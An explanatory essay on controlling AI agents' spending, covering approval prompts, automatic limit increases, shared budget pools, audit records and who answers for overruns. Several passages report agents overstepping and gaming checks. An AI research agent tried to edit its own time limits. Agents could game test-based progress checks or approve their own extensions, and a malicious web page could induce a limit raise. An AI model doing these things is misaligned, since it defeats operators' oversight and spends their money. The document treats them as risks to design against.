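These findings apply only partly to budget prompts. One difference is that people see budget prompts less often. Anthropic describes developers making dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. In the earlier example, 15 of the 100 runs need a decision at a $4 limit, so an operator who starts 20 runs a day would get about three requests.

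The right answer is also "no" much more often for budget requests than for permission prompts. Ten of those 15 runs will never finish, whereas most permission prompts are for routine commands. A 97% approval rate might be reasonable for permissions, but for budget requests it would mean approving nearly every run that will never finish. An approver who raises all 15 limits to $10 gets the same result as a fixed $10 ceiling, except that the runs take longer.

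Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, presents for approval. A plan describes a whole piece of work, and the user sees it before most of that work begins. Some rejections may only be requests for changes, but the rate suggests that people respond differently to a proposal they can assess. They may therefore consider a detailed budget request more carefully than a bare "Continue?" prompt.

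Approval of bare prompts can become automatic. In *Please remove the 25 agent iterative exectuion limit*, a Cursor user complains of having to write a script that finds the continue button and clicks it. This is one person's complaint about a step limit that stopped ordinary work, but it shows that when a limit is too low, the prompts can continue without a person deciding whether to approve each one.

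No study cited here measures how often people approve larger budgets or how often they are right, so operators should measure this themselves. Approval rates and response times are easy to record, but a better test is to mix in requests from old runs whose outcomes are known, where the answers have no effect. If approvers extend the runs that failed as readily as the ones that finished, their approval isn't helping to screen out bad runs.

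### A request at half past midnight

Suppose a run starts at 11 p.m. and its result is due by 3 a.m. At 12:30 a.m. it reaches its spending limit with about an hour of work left. The approver is asleep and won't see the request until 8 a.m.

If the run's four-hour time limit counts clock time, it expires at 3 a.m., and the approver would have to raise it as well as the spending limit. If the limit counts only working time, the run has used an hour and a half and has two and a half hours left in the morning. It could then finish at about 9 a.m., six hours after the result was needed.

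The request should therefore include the last useful time for an answer. With an hour of work left, that is 2 a.m., or 1:30 with some margin for a poor estimate. The operator could set up the following sequence:

- At 12:30, the harness pauses the run and sends the request to the main approver.
- At 12:45, if there is no answer, it sends the same request to a deputy who is on call or in another time zone.
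- At 1:15, it reminds both of them.
- At 1:30, it closes the run, saves the work and reports that nobody answered.

The operator may have to build reminders for the person who approves increases. Anthropic's service can notify other software when a session reaches its budget, but Avilla notes that it does so only once per session. If that person is asleep when the notification reaches their phone, the run stays paused.

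A permission request can also hide a budget pause. If one sub-agent is waiting for permission to use a tool while another has reached the budget, Anthropic reports the session as waiting for the permission. Someone could answer that request and leave without noticing that the run still can't continue. A notification should list every decision the run is waiting for.

If the approver doesn't respond, the harness should treat the request as refused. Otherwise, every request made at night would be approved after a delay without anyone reviewing it. *loop_guard.rs* in koda_core, part of a small open-source agent, follows this rule. By default, it prompts the user after 200 steps to decide whether to continue, and it stops the run if there is no user to prompt. If the result would still have some value in the morning, the harness can pause the run instead of closing it, and the approver can decide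 at 8 a.m. based on the result's reduced value.

The main approver's deputy needs the authority to raise the limit up to a set amount, and the same evidence the main approver gets. A deputy who didn't launch the run may not know what the result is worth, so the request should include that, or at least what will happen if the task isn't done by 3 a.m.

Two approvers can also answer the same request at the same time. If each adds $4 to a $4 limit, the limit may become $12, whereas if each sets it to $8, it ends up at $8. The harness should either have approvers set a new total or accept only one answer per request, which it can do with an identifier like the one in Copilot's event.

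Anthropic charges 8 cents an hour for the time a session is active, so a night spent idle waiting for approval should add little or nothing to the bill. Losing the cache matters more because it makes the next call much more expensive. Other people may also change the files or data while the run is paused, so the agent should check them before it continues.

The harness can shorten the wait by asking for approval before the agent reaches the limit. In the run from the cost table, a harness that asked at 80% of the $4 limit would send its request after step 55, and the agent could take six more steps before the harness stopped it at step 61. That might save a few minutes during the day, but it won't help much at night.

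Waking someone is rarely worthwhile for a run this small. In the 100-run example, raising the limit from $4 to $8 has an expected gain of $2.67, which pays for less than three minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour. For small overnight runs, the operator should decide on the higher limit before going to bed. Having a deputy on call makes sense when a missed deadline would cost hundreds of dollars or more.

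### Learning from repeated requests

A single request is weak evidence about whether the original limit was sensible, but a series of them can show that something needs to change. The media agency PMG introduced its daily limit of $50 per employee in May, according to Digiday's *S4 and Monks are trying to get ahead*. When staff reach the limit repeatedly, PMG treats it as a reason to talk to them. Dillon Larberg, its consulting and strategy director, calls this "a human in the loop moment" in Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging*.

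A manager who reviews several days of an employee's work can address the reasons the employee reaches a $50 daily limit. The employee may be using an expensive model for simple work, writing task descriptions with too little detail, or doing a job that needs more than $50 a day. Approving or refusing more money for a single run doesn't fix any of these problems, and it requires the manager to guess whether an unfinished run will succeed.

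Brainlabs, another agency, reviews results more directly. Employees who use up their tier of spending show their work to a department head, who moves them up to the next tier if the work is good, Digiday reports. Finished work is easier to judge than an agent's chances of success, but good work doesn't show that all the spending was necessary. Uber limits each employee's spending to $1,500 a month and considers requests for more case by case, according to SemiAnalysis.

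Digiday gives no figures on how often these conversations lead to larger budgets or whether they reduce waste. Staff may also avoid the meeting by abandoning useful work just before they reach the limit.

An operator can apply the same idea to types of task. In the 100-run example, a $2 limit produces 30 requests, and half of them come from runs that would finish at $3. Raising the first limit to $4 removes those 15 requests and leaves the approver with the 15 that need a decision. The operator could review the first limit whenever more than a fifth of the last 50 runs of the same task led to a request for an increase. At the rates in the example, a $2 limit would trigger that review and a $4 limit usually wouldn't.

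## Automatic increases up to a bound, with a person beyond it

An operator can let the harness grant routine increases and ask a person only about the rest. A run that needs one more dollar then doesn't have to wake anybody. When a run reaches its limit, the harness follows a rule like this one:

```
if limit = ceiling:
    save the work and stop
new_limit = min(limit + increment, ceiling)
if the progress check passes
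   and new_limit <= automatic bound
   and spending in the last 30 minutes <= rate bound
   and automatic increases so far < maximum number:
       limit = new_limit
       continue the run
else:
       pause and ask a person
```

The automatic bound is the highest limit that the harness can set by itself. Above that bound, only a person can raise the limit, up to the ceiling. For example, a run could start with a limit of $4 and get increases of $1, with an automatic bound of $8 and a ceiling of $20. It could also have a rate bound of $5 per half hour and allow at most six automatic increases.

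### What each condition catches

An agent stuck in a slow loop can meet all the numerical conditions for a long time. If it keeps re-reading the same files at ten cents a minute, its spending takes 40 minutes to rise from $4 to $8. Only the progress check, such as a protected set of tests or a search for repeated calls, would catch the loop sooner.

The bound on the total catches a run that is making real progress on a task that costs too much. If a feature is worth $20 and the agent gets one more test to pass with each dollar it spends, it will pass every progress check even if finishing the feature takes $40. The bound also limits the loss when the progress check is wrong.

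The rate bound matters most when spending figures reach the harness late, because the overshoot is then roughly the spending rate multiplied by the delay. An agent whose sub-agents together spend $3 a minute can go $15 over any limit if the figures arrive five minutes late. A harness that reserves money before each call avoids this overshoot, so its rate bound mainly gives people time to notice something odd. The operator should measure the rate over a fairly long period. The research run in Avilla's demonstration spent 12 cents in its first 14 seconds, which is about $31 an hour, but the whole run cost only $1.83.

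If every increase is $1 and the run has only a spending limit, the maximum number of increases is redundant because four increases already reach the $8 bound. The maximum becomes useful when the harness also grants steps and time. An agent that checks every minute whether a build has finished could receive dozens of extra steps while spending very little. The count can also catch a run whose spending counter has reset by mistake, as long as the harness stores the two numbers separately.

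The ceiling is there for the person. An approver who says yes to everything can still spend no more than $20 on the run.

### Equal and doubling increments

After *k* increases of a fixed amount *d*, a run that started with a limit of *L*₀ has a limit of

*L*₀ + *kd*.

If each increase doubles the limit instead, it becomes

*L*₀ × 2^*k*.

With a first limit of $10 and equal increases of $10, the two schedules separate quickly:

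| Increases | Equal | Doubling | 50 runs, equal | 50 runs, doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $10 | $10 | $500 | $500 |
| 1 | $20 | $20 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $30 | $40 | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| 3 | $40 | $80 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 4 | $50 | $160 | $2,500 | $8,000 |
| 5 | $60 | $320 | $3,000 | $16,000 |

Doubling the limit made sense when a person was approving an unfamiliar run, because it took five approvals instead of 17. When the harness approves increases automatically, it can run 17 checks that each take little compute. Small equal increases are then usually better, because the harness checks for progress more often and commits less money each time.

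Doubling also needs a much better progress check. Suppose a hopeless run passes each check with probability *q*, independently of the earlier checks. It receives its *k*th increase with probability *q*^*k*. An equal increase therefore adds *dq*^*k* to the expected waste, which shrinks every time. A doubling adds

*L*₀ × 2^(*k*−1) × *q*^*k* = (*L*₀/2) × (2*q*)^*k*.

If the check catches half of the hopeless runs each time, every doubling adds $5 of expected waste per hopeless run. If it catches fewer, each doubling adds more than the last. If it catches only a fifth, the expected waste over five increases is about $27 per hopeless run with equal increments and $126 with doubling. The actual waste is probably higher, because a check that misses a hopeless run once is likely to miss it again.

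"Equal" can mean equal dollars or equal steps, and these differ because later steps cost more. In the run from the earlier cost table, the first $4 pays for 63 steps, the second $4 for 38 and the third $4 for 29.

### A shared pool for all the runs

The table's last column shows what a bound on each run does not limit. If *N* runs can each reach a limit of *M*, the operator's exposure is *NM*, and launching more agents increases *N*. According to Briefs' *OpenClaw's Creator Spent $1.3 Million On AI Tokens In One Month* (2026), Peter Steinberger, who created the OpenClaw agent and now works at OpenAI, used $1.3 million of tokens in 30 days across roughly 100 coding agents. OpenAI is paying the bill. That is about $435 per agent per day, so at this scale even a modest increase for each agent is expensive in total.

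Requests for higher limits may also arrive at the same time, because they often share a cause. If a package server goes down, 50 agents can all start retrying against it. An operator who treats the 50 requests for increases as independent will underestimate how likely the worst case is.

A shared pool *P* limits all the runs together. The harness adds one more condition to the rule, and grants an increase only if

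(sum of all current limits) + (the increase) ≤ *P*.

A finished run counts only for what it spent, which frees the rest of its limit. Since no run can spend more than its limit, the total can't exceed *P*, apart from any overshoot. If the harness compared the pool only with what the runs have spent so far, it could allocate the same unspent money to several runs. The pool also needs a lock, as a budget shared by sub-agents does.

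Zhang's runtime could enforce a pool like this if the operator put all the runs under one parent budget, because the runtime also counts each run's use against the parent.

A $1,000 pool shared by 50 runs with $10 limits leaves $500 for increases, enough for 50 increases of $10 each. If ten runs take five increases each, the other 40 get none, even if they were closer to finishing, so each run still needs its own bound. When the pool is nearly empty, it is better to ask a person which runs should get the remaining money than to give it to whichever run reaches its limit first.

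### Harris and Raviv's model of capital budgeting

Head offices had this problem with division managers long before anyone had it with agents. Harris and Raviv (1996), in *The Capital Budgeting Process*, model how a company allocates money when the people who know the projects also want to spend more. The main assumptions are:

- The manager knows how good the project is, and head office doesn't.
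- The manager benefits from controlling larger and more profitable projects, as Brusco and Panunzi (2018), in *Internal Financing, Managerial Compensation and Multiple Tasks*, restate the assumption.
- Head office can learn the truth by auditing the project, but the audit is costly.
- There is one project and one decision.

*Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) summarizes the best procedure as an initial spending limit that the manager can raise under the threat of an audit. Head office doesn't have to investigate small projects, and a manager who asks for more than the limit risks being found out if the project doesn't deserve the extra money.

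The threat of an audit can deter false requests even if head office audits only some of them. Suppose a manager gains 10 from getting money that the project doesn't need, but loses 30 if an audit exposes this. If head office audits a share *a* of requests, the manager's average gain from an inflated request is 10(1 − *a*) − 30*a*. This is negative when *a* is above one quarter, so auditing slightly more than one in four requests is enough to deter inflated ones.

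Harris and Raviv find that companies can still invest too little when capital is very productive and too much when it isn't. The spending limit partly explains this. A manager with a poor project spends the whole allowance because there is no later project to save it for, while a very good project may get less than it should because proving its quality is expensive.

Most of the incentives in this model don't carry over to an agent. The threat of an audit doesn't deter it, and neither does the threat of termination in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. Auditing a quarter of its requests would therefore catch about a quarter of the bad ones and deter none of the others. Head office wants to learn whether the agent will finish and how much more it needs, but the agent doesn't reliably know, since models are poor at predicting either. An agent that finishes for $1 under a $4 limit normally stops,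 so it also lacks the incentive to use up its allowance.

The part about the cost of checking does carry over, because it concerns the operator. Harris and Raviv (1998), in *Capital Budgeting and Delegation*, find that head office delegates more when investigating projects costs more. If a test suite can check a run for a few cents, the harness should check before every increase. If only a person can judge the work, it makes sense to allow more spending before someone reviews it.

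The model also fits the developer who launches the agent reasonably well. She usually knows more about the task than whoever pays for it, and may want more agent time than the company would choose. Malenko studies a manager who has a series of projects. In the best arrangement, the manager has an account that head office refills at a set rate. She pays for small projects from this account, and head office doesn't need to audit them because spending on one leaves her less for later projects. Head office audits large projects and pays for them separately, even if her account could have covered the cost. For agents, this would mean giving each developer a steadily refilled allowance and having a person review any single large run, however much of the allowance is left.

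### Snowflake's thresholds and ZenSearch's resumptions

Some products already combine automatic rules with a person's decision, though in different orders. Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents* describes monthly budgets for agents that work with a company's data. In the documented setup, a small program in the database removes users' access to the agent when spending reaches 100% of the agent's monthly budget. An administrator can then restore access for some users, for instance during earnings season. At 200%, the program removes access again as a hard stop. Operators can set these thresholds anywhere up to 500%.

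Here the person grants the first increase and the software limits what follows. The person decides who may use the agent but doesn't look at any particular run. With a budget of 10,000 credits, the restored users can spend the next 10,000 on anything. An administrator could also restore access after the hard stop at 200%, because the program that does so doesn't check how much users have spent.

The larger problem is that enforcement can lag. Snowflake warns that it can take up to eight hours after spending passes a threshold, or two hours with a faster option. An agent using 500 credits an hour could reach 24,000 credits before the stop at 20,000 took effect. Operators can also trigger an action from projected spending, for example when the forecast for the month reaches 75% of the budget. This works as a rough limit on the rate of spending and gives them some warning before the delay matters.

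ZenSearch's *Cost & Auto-Resume* describes a version of this for single runs of agents that search a company's information. Each run has budgets for cost, model calls, tool calls, tokens and time. When a run exceeds any of these budgets, it writes a partial answer and saves its state. In a chat, the user can click "Continue" to resume the run with fresh budgets. Scheduled runs resume automatically the next time the scheduler checks, up to a maximum that is typically three resumes. After that, the platform abandons the run.

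If each fresh allowance is as large as the first, a run with *R* resumptions can use (*R* + 1) times its original budget, so three resumptions raise a $4 limit to $16. The single count usefully limits several budgets at once, and an optional daily cap for each team works as a shared pool. But ZenSearch describes no progress check before a scheduled run resumes. A run stuck in a loop gets the same three resumptions as one that is nearly finished, and once they are used up, nobody considers whether to allow another.

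### Refills without a bound

Automatic refills of prepaid accounts are a simpler version of the same idea, but they often have no upper bound and no person who must approve further increases. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, describes how Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, had set up an account for his coding sessions that charged his card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. He was coding from his phone over dinner one weekend when he checked his usage and found that the session had cost him $1,000.

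In terms of the rule above, the only condition for a refill was an empty account. His limit after *k* refills was *L*₀ + $1,000*k*, with no maximum for *k*, so only the card's credit limit could have stopped the spending. Unlike many of his employees, he had no limit beyond which he had to ask for more.

The loss was small for a company of Maxio's size, and Jenkins called it annoying rather than serious. The agent also wasn't running unattended. Jenkins blames some of the waste on using expensive models for simple work, and some on conversations that drifted off topic while he kept asking for more. A search for repeated calls might well have missed this waste. With a limit of $200 a day, he would have had to decide whether to continue after a fifth of the money was spent.

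### Many small increases

Smaller refills don't solve the problem, because they can add up unnoticed. In *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026), a technology journalist describes returning from two weeks in Europe to find that OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. His coding agent, running on a computer at home, had got stuck in a loop reviewing the same data. He had never limited the number of refills, and nearly 100 charges added up to just under $500.

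Almost any of the missing conditions would have helped. A maximum of five top-ups would have limited the new charges to $25, and a progress check could easily have detected the repetition.

Splitting an increase into smaller ones can also defeat a rule that does involve a person. If the harness refers only increases above $5 to a person, twenty increases of $4 can add $80 without anyone seeing them. The harness should instead apply the threshold to the total it has granted since a person last reviewed the run. This takes some care when runs are resumed. In ZenSearch, a resumption appears as a new child run, so an auditor has to add up the whole chain to find the cost of the task.

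People can split work across separate runs too. A developer who expects a task to cost $20 can divide it into three runs, each below an $8 automatic bound. This may be good practice, because smaller tasks are easier to check, but the bound no longer limits the task's total cost. A limit for each developer would still limit it, as would Malenko's refilled account, because every small run draws the account down.

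### Progress checks that agents learn to satisfy

If the agent can see what earns an increase, an automatic rule gives it a regular reason to look productive. Suppose the harness adds a dollar to the spending limit whenever another test passes, and reports this in the conversation. The agent might do the easy parts first, write code that only satisfies the tests, or divide the work into many trivial steps. It could do this without wanting the money. If the operator later trains a model on runs that reached the end, or keeps the instructions that produced the most finished runs, habits that pass the check will spread whether or not they produce good work.

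Hiding the budget altogether would be a mistake. Ye and Tan cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that larger tool-call budgets alone didn't improve agents' performance, but making agents aware of their budgets helped them use the extra calls. A reasonable compromise is to tell the agent how much it has left, but not which tests the harness will run before granting more.

A person should also review a random sample of automatic increases. The operator will learn from this whether the check still works, though it won't deter the agent. If a fifth of the increases are mistakes, a sample of 20 has about a 99% chance of containing at least one. If one in twenty is a mistake, the chance is only 64%, so finding no mistakes in a sample of 20 isn't much reassurance. The reviewer has to look at the finished work, since repeating the harness's check would only reproduce its errors.

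### Bounds that drift upward

The automatic bound can rise even when the tasks don't change. Suppose an operator reviews it every quarter and sets it 25% above the 99th percentile of all recent runs. Runs that will never succeed but keep passing the progress check will reach the bound. If they make up more than 1% of runs, and a person refuses to extend them, the 99th percentile is the old bound. Each review then raises the bound by 25%, so after a year an $8 bound has become $19.53.

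Using only finished runs removes that loop but leaves another. People give agents larger tasks once the limits allow it, and the new records then appear to justify the higher bound. The operator should also check what was produced by the runs whose usage fell between the old bound and the new one, and lower the bound if they produced very little.

A bound defined as a percentage of a budget can rise without anybody reviewing it. If an administrator raises a Snowflake budget from 10,000 to 12,000 credits to stop frequent interruptions, the hard stop at 200% moves from 20,000 to 24,000. Setting the hard stop as a separate amount prevents this. A temporary increase should have an end date, because people who ask for a higher bound when work is blocked have little reason to ask for a lower one afterwards.

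### A second model as first reviewer

When code can't judge progress, an operator may want another model to review the request before a person does. The best-documented reviewer of this kind, Claude Code's automated check, judges commands instead of budgets. It caught far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did.

In an earlier version that Anthropic describes, a quick first stage decides whether an action looks suspicious and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick stage wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. However, on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, adding the slower stage raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate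 for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that something the user had said authorised it. A budget reviewer could similarly mistake "finish this today" for approval to spend any amount of money.

Anthropic doesn't show its reviewer the agent's messages, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Including those messages and the tools' output made the reviewer less accurate. A budget reviewer should probably not read the agent's explanations either, given how easily a colleague's recommendation swayed the models in Ramp Labs' experiment. But it needs evidence of progress, and much of that is in the tools' output. The harness can instead run protected tests itself and give the reviewer only the results.

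Putting a person behind such a reviewer doesn't guarantee much extra safety. In the experiment with paid testers, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and Anthropic reports that the testers refused only six of those 116. But the testers were reviewing every command, and a person who sees only a few doubtful cases may be more careful.

The accuracy figures for commands are weak evidence of how well budget requests can be reviewed. A reviewer can often recognise a dangerous command from its text, but judging a budget request means predicting whether unfinished work will succeed. Without outside advice, even the best model in Ramp Labs' experiment was right only 67% of the time.

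That isn't good enough to help in the 100-run example. Of the 15 runs unfinished at $4, extending one of the five good ones to $8 gains $16, and extending one of the ten hopeless ones loses $4. Extending all 15 gains $40. If a reviewer judges both kinds correctly with probability *a* and the harness follows its decision, the expected gain is

5 × 16*a* − 10 × 4(1 − *a*) = 120*a* − 40.

This is more than $40 only if *a* is above two-thirds, so the best of Ramp's models would roughly break even before the operator paid for the reviews. A review that read the full 133,000-token history of the run in the cost table would cost about 67 cents at Opus prices, so reviewing 15 requests would cost about $10.

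A reviewer can be more useful if its refusal sends the request to a person instead of ending the run, because a mistake then takes up a few minutes of that person's attention rather than losing a $20 result. Its approval should count only if the other conditions also hold. Claude Code has a similar fallback. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user or, if the run is unattended, ends the run.

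## Who may raise a limit, what is recorded and who answers for it

The operator has to decide who may change the rules for raising limits, as well as who may grant increases. A developer whose runs keep stopping at an $8 automatic bound can ask an approver for more money. If she has access to the configuration, she can also raise the bound to $30 or loosen the progress check, and then her runs will rarely need an approver. Either change has a larger effect than any single increase, and it may take only one edit to a file.

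### Four separate powers

| Power | Who could hold it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for an increase | The agent, the harness or the person who launched the run | "This run needs $8 to finish" |
| Granting an increase | The automatic rule up to $8, an approver up to $20 | Raising one run's limit from $4 to $8 |
| Changing the rule | The rule's owner, after a second person has reviewed the change | Raising the automatic bound from $8 to $12 for every run |
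| Changing the ceiling | Whoever is responsible for the whole budget | Raising the ceiling from $20 to $50 |

An approver who wrongly raises one run's limit from $4 to $20 can lose at most $16. A rule's owner who raises the automatic bound from $8 to $12 exposes the operator to another $4 on every run, or $80 a day at 20 runs a day, and nobody reviews those increases individually. Changes to the rule therefore deserve more review than a single increase. It is also better to make them when no run is waiting, because someone with a half-finished task is badly placed to judge a rule that will apply to everyone else's tasks.

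A ceiling doesn't really limit an approver who can also change it. In a small company, one person may have to grant increases, own the rule and set the ceiling. That person can still keep the decisions separate by changing the rule and the ceiling only between runs.

Some settings work like limits but aren't called limits. If someone enters half the true price in the harness's price list, a $4 limit allows $8 of model calls. If someone switches a run to a model that costs five times as much, a 50-step limit allows about five times the spending. AWS recommends a cost review before an operator adds expensive tools, upgrades the model or lets an agent do more by itself. The same review should cover changes to the price list.

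### Why the agent should only be able to ask

An agent may be the first to find evidence that a task is larger than expected, so it is useful to let it ask for a higher limit. But it shouldn't be able to approve its own request. Agents tend to underestimate how much work remains, and when Ramp Labs let an agent decide on its own extensions, the agent approved most of them. If an agent can raise its own limit, an attacker may also be able to make it do so through a malicious web page that it reads.

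An agent may try to raise its own limits without outside encouragement, because it can treat a limit as an obstacle to finishing the task. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that a research agent from the company Sakana AI sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the time limits on its experiments. The paper recommends strict sandboxing, which means running the agent in a container with restricted internet access and limited storage. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the same system, repeats this advice and also recommends limiting the processes the agent can start.

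A container doesn't help if the limit is inside it, because the agent can still edit a timer that it shares a container with. The harness should keep the limits, the counters, the price list and the record of approvals somewhere the agent's credentials can't write to. There are several less obvious ways for an agent to reach them:

- An agent that works in the folder containing its own budget file can edit the file, and the new number may apply from the next session.
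- If the harness's access key is readable from the agent's environment, the agent may be able to raise its session's budget with a single request, as Avilla's demonstration code did.
- An agent that controls a logged-in browser can click the approver's button.
- An agent that can launch new runs can get a fresh limit without touching the old one.

An auditor can test this by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to change the limit, reset the counter, answer an approval request and start another run. The first three attempts should fail, and a new run should draw on the same budget. The agent can safely be allowed to *read* its remaining budget.

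### A record of each increase

The harness should record every request, including the ones that an approver refuses or never answers. Take the earlier run that had spent $3.76 of its $4 limit, and suppose that the approver raised the limit to $8. The record could look like this:

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Run and task | Run 318, export feature for the billing page |
| Request | From the harness at 14:02, because the next call didn't fit within the limit |
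| Granted by | M. Ortiz, approver on duty, at 14:09 |
| Rule | Spending rule, version 6: an approver may raise one run to at most $20 |
| Old limit | $4.00, with $3.76 spent |
| New limit | $8.00 |
| Other limits, unchanged | 150 steps and four hours of working time |
| Earlier increases | $2.00 to $4.00 at 13:20, by M. Ortiz |
| Evidence shown | Saved copy of the request: 9 of 14 protected tests pass, no repeated calls, a third of similar runs finished by $8, agent's estimate about $1.00 |
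| Reason | Tests are improving and the customer needs the export tomorrow |
| Result | Finished at step 90 for $6.67, all 14 tests pass |

The run cost another $2.91 after the increase, nearly three times what the agent had estimated. This example is invented, but with a few hundred real records, an operator could see how much to add to its agents' estimates.

The result is the easiest field to leave blank, because the run finishes after the approver has moved on. The harness should fill it in automatically. Without it, a reviewer can tell from the records who approved what, but not whether the approval was right. A refusal needs a result too, such as whether somebody later restarted the task and what that cost.

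When a rule raises a limit automatically, the "granted by" field should contain the rule's version and its owner's name, and the evidence should include the result of each condition. An auditor can't tell from an entry that reads only "system" which progress check the run passed. The harness should also save a copy of the evidence rather than a link, because the agent will probably have changed the files by the time anyone looks.

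A record is safest when nobody can edit old entries and people make corrections by adding new ones. Dakota, a company whose service lets agents pay from a digital wallet, handles payment limits this way. Raising a limit takes one signature and adds a new version of the agent's authority, while the old version remains readable. Past spending counts toward the new limit, so an agent that has spent 9,000 of its monthly 10,000 when the limit rises to 20,000 has 11,000 left.

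Previously, Dakota's customers had to cancel the old authority and create a new one to raise a limit, which reset the count of money spent. An agent that had already spent 9,000 could then have spent another 20,000, for a total of 29,000 in the month, although the new authority showed a limit of 20,000. An auditor should check whether raising a limit in other products also resets the count.

*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes putting much of this information into a signed receipt that the software checks before each action. The receipt identifies the authorisation behind it, the actions it permits, the budget and its units, the expiry and any earlier authority it derives from. An auditor could use the link to the earlier authority to trace a sub-agent's money back to the original grant. The proposal is one person's experimental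 draft and not a standard, so few products are likely to support it yet.

Many logs record an agent's actions but not their cost. The advertising technology company PubMatic time-stamps every change its agents make and stores how they made it, according to Digiday. The log doesn't include the token cost of a sequence of actions, so Rise, an agency that uses it, has to estimate that cost from other figures. With a log like this, an operator can reconstruct what the agent did but can't easily tell which actions a particular limit increase paid for.

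### Who answers under each scheme

Answering for an increase means explaining it and correcting whatever went wrong. Paying for it is usually simpler, because the operator owes the model provider for the tokens no matter who made the decision.

Whoever sets a fixed ceiling answers for it, including for false stops. If a $4 ceiling stops a run that needed another 50 cents, and a customer misses a deadline because of it, the person who chose $4 should explain the choice. The developer who launched the run answers for the task description and for choosing an agent for the job. If the run spends $9 despite the $4 ceiling, the problem is in the harness, and whoever maintains it has to explain what happened.

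When a person approves each increase, the approver and the designer of the approval request share responsibility. If an approver keeps clicking "continue" on a prompt whose step counter resets each time, and the run produces nothing, the approver might have kept count, but the designer chose a display that didn't show the total. If the request instead shows repeated calls and no newly passed tests, and the approver still grants another $16, the approver is at fault.

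When a rule raises limits automatically, the rule's owner answers for every increase it grants, and the approver answers only for increases beyond the automatic bound. If an automatic increase from $4 to $8 is wasted, the owner answers for the loss even though nobody reviewed the increase. The owner is responsible, rather than the developer who launched the run, because the owner chose both the progress check and the bound.

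Judging the owner on many runs is fairer than judging them on one. An operator that adopts a progress check knowing it wrongly passes one hopeless run in five has accepted those losses in advance, but an owner who never measured the error rate is more accountable for them.

Every rule needs a named owner, and someone has to take over when that person leaves. An operator that keeps a vendor's default, such as ZenSearch's three resumptions, is responsible for it. Sometimes nobody else can answer for a rule. Jenkins, for example, had himself set up the automatic refills that added $1,000 at a time to his account.

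Different people may answer for an agent's work and for its cost. Jonathan Whiteside of the agency Dept told Digiday that "every deliverable has an accountable human", whether an AI or a junior employee produced it. That is sensible for the quality of a media plan. But if an agent spent $300 on the plan because a colleague's rule kept raising its limit, the account manager who delivered the plan can't do much about that rule.

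### Whether the approver just takes the blame

Recording an approver's name could make things worse if the approver has little real control and the name mainly gives the company somebody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this pattern in accidents with automated systems. In those cases, the nearest human operator took the blame, which protected the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

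One of the cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full throughout. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, attention likewise turned quickly to the safety driver, although the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and Uber's system had switched off the car's own automatic braking.

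Elish's account of how regulators certify autopilots is closer to the budget case. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. Budget approval can work the same way. The harness counts correctly, pauses on time and sends its request, and a person clicks yes. If the run then wastes $300, the approval is the only visible mistake, even if that person had answered so many prompts that they no longer read them.

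The objection is a good one, but it applies more to badly designed approval than to approval in general. An operator can set a rule that approvers answer for a decision only if they were free to refuse, the request contained what they needed to judge it, and they had enough time to read it. Otherwise, whoever designed or staffed the approval process answers for the decision.

In the earlier overnight example, the designer is responsible for a bad decision if the request leaves out what the finished task is worth, but the deputy is responsible if the request is complete and the deputy approves it without opening it.

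These conditions fit Elish's cases fairly well. By her account, the Three Mile Island operators knew that something was wrong but had neither the information nor the authority to correct it. The conditions fit the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, less well. They had enough information to react, but years of automation had left two of the three with little practice at flying without it. This suggests that an approver also needs practice. The old requests that an operator mixes in as a test could provide some, if the approvers learn the results.

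A weakness of this reply is that the company both writes the conditions and judges whether it met them, and after an expensive failure it has an interest in deciding that it did. Elish expects people to blame human operators mainly right after a widely reported accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The public heard about it only after months of inquiry, and by then investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. A company can likewise investigate before assigning blame if it puts the conditions in writing beforehand and checks what the approver actually saw.

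Approvers could also misuse the conditions by claiming after every bad decision that they hadn't known enough. To prevent this, an approver who lacks information should refuse by default and not be blamed for the stopped run. Anyone who approves without it takes on the risk. This stops working once managers start complaining about refusals.

Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability, and her cases are much more serious than a wasted token budget. They are probably a better guide to the pattern of blame here than to its strength.

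### Signed permission for agents that buy things

When an agent makes purchases, the seller and the payment companies also need to know its limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives it to them in signed digital documents called mandates. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. If the user won't be present for the purchase, they sign an "open" version of each mandate, which contains only constraints. The agent later signs a "closed" version for one specific purchase.

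The sample data in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* show how this works for a pair of limited-edition sneakers:

1. The user signs an open checkout mandate for that model from one named shop, and an open payment mandate for at most $200. Both expire after an hour.
2. The agent finds the sneakers at the shop for $199 and signs closed mandates for that purchase.
3. The shop checks the item against the checkout mandate. The credential provider, which supplies the payment details, checks the amount and the shop against the payment mandate.
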